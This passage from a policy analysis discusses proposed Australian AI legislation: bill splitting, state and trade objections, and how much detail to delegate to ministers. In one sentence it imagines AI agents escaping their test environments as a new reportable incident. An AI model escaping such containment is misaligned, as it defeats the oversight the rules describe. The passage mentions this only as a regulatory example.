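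The senators who support strict power rules may not support the copyright changes. The joint committee's major-party members want an easier way for AI companies to pay creators. Pocock wants no change to copyright law without full public consultation and the consent of most rights holders. If both measures were in one bill, a senator who agreed with him on copyright but supported the data centre rules would have to accept or reject them together. Two bills would let Labor pass the data centre rules with the Greens and the copyright changes with the Coalition, much as it did with guns and hate crimes. But if the copyright bill failed, companies would face conditions for training models in Australia without a practical way to license the data.

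State objections could narrow the energy duties, as Queensland and the Northern Territory showed in August. Both governments are on the same side of politics as the federal Coalition, so a bill that relied on Liberal votes would probably give them more freedom on gas. A court challenge would come after the bill passed, since the High Court generally rules on Acts, not bills. Such a challenge could make companies reluctant to spend on compliance until they knew the result.

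Trading partners may also press for changes, and Albanese promised in July to consult them closely. Most leading frontier developers outside China are American, so even neutral safety duties would fall heavily on American companies. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. Chip limits would especially damage a plan that depends on new data centres. But Parliament passed the digital duty of care despite the American ambassador's objections.

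Conditions that favour local companies are more likely to draw trade complaints than safety duties are. A rule requiring every developer to report intrusions treats Australian and foreign companies alike, but the joint committee also wants to reserve computing capacity for domestic use, which is harder to present as neutral. *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026) reports that some local technology companies went further and urged the government to bypass free trade agreements if necessary to buy from Australian suppliers. The government may find it easier to drop such preferences than to defend them in a trade dispute.

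### How much to leave to ministers

The government could postpone some of these arguments by passing a short Act and leaving the details to delegated rules. Albanese seemed to favour this in July, when he warned that trying to legislate for every risk could cost Australia investment.

There is a good practical case for letting a minister set details through rules. The digital duty of care took two years from announcement to passage, and frontier models change much faster than that. If companies found a new way for agents to escape their test environments, a minister could add it to the list of reportable incidents within weeks. The minister can also use rules to correct mistakes. If developers avoided a 30 megawatt threshold by building several 29 megawatt centres side by side, the minister could close the loophole before more opened.

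But a minister can weaken a duty just as quickly. Raising the threshold from 30 to 60 megawatts would free a 50 megawatt data centre from its power duties without a vote in Parliament. The companies that would save money are the most likely to ask for such a change, while the households that might pay slightly more for electricity would probably never hear of it.

Parliament can strike out a rule after a minister makes it, but this is a clumsy form of control. Senators generally cannot change the rule's wording. If the first rule on incident reporting allowed 30 days for a report and they wanted three, they would have to accept the 30 days or reject the rule and have no deadline. The procedure can also be slow. Its two periods of 15 sitting days could take about six months in a year with 60 sitting days, and the rule would normally apply throughout.

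The social media law shows how much can depend on such rules. Parliament set the minimum age at 16 and the maximum fine at $49.5 million, but let the minister exempt kinds of service. When the bill was before Parliament in 2024, the government said it would exempt YouTube. In July 2025 a new minister decided not to, so the ban covered one of the most popular services among teenagers without another vote. That may have been the right decision, and it came more than four months before the duty began. But members who had voted for the bill partly because of the exemption had no say in the final wording.

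A similar division could suit the AI Standards. Parliament could decide who is covered, what the main duties are and how large the fines can be, and leave technical tests and reporting forms to ministers. The Act could delay changes that weaken a duty until the period for striking them out had ended, but let urgent safety rules apply at once. The permanent inquiry into AI proposed by the joint committee could review new rules quickly, as the committee suggested in October. The inquiry would need to see the rules in draft, because once a rule is in force, the inquiry's only formal remedy would be to persuade a house of Parliament to strike it out.
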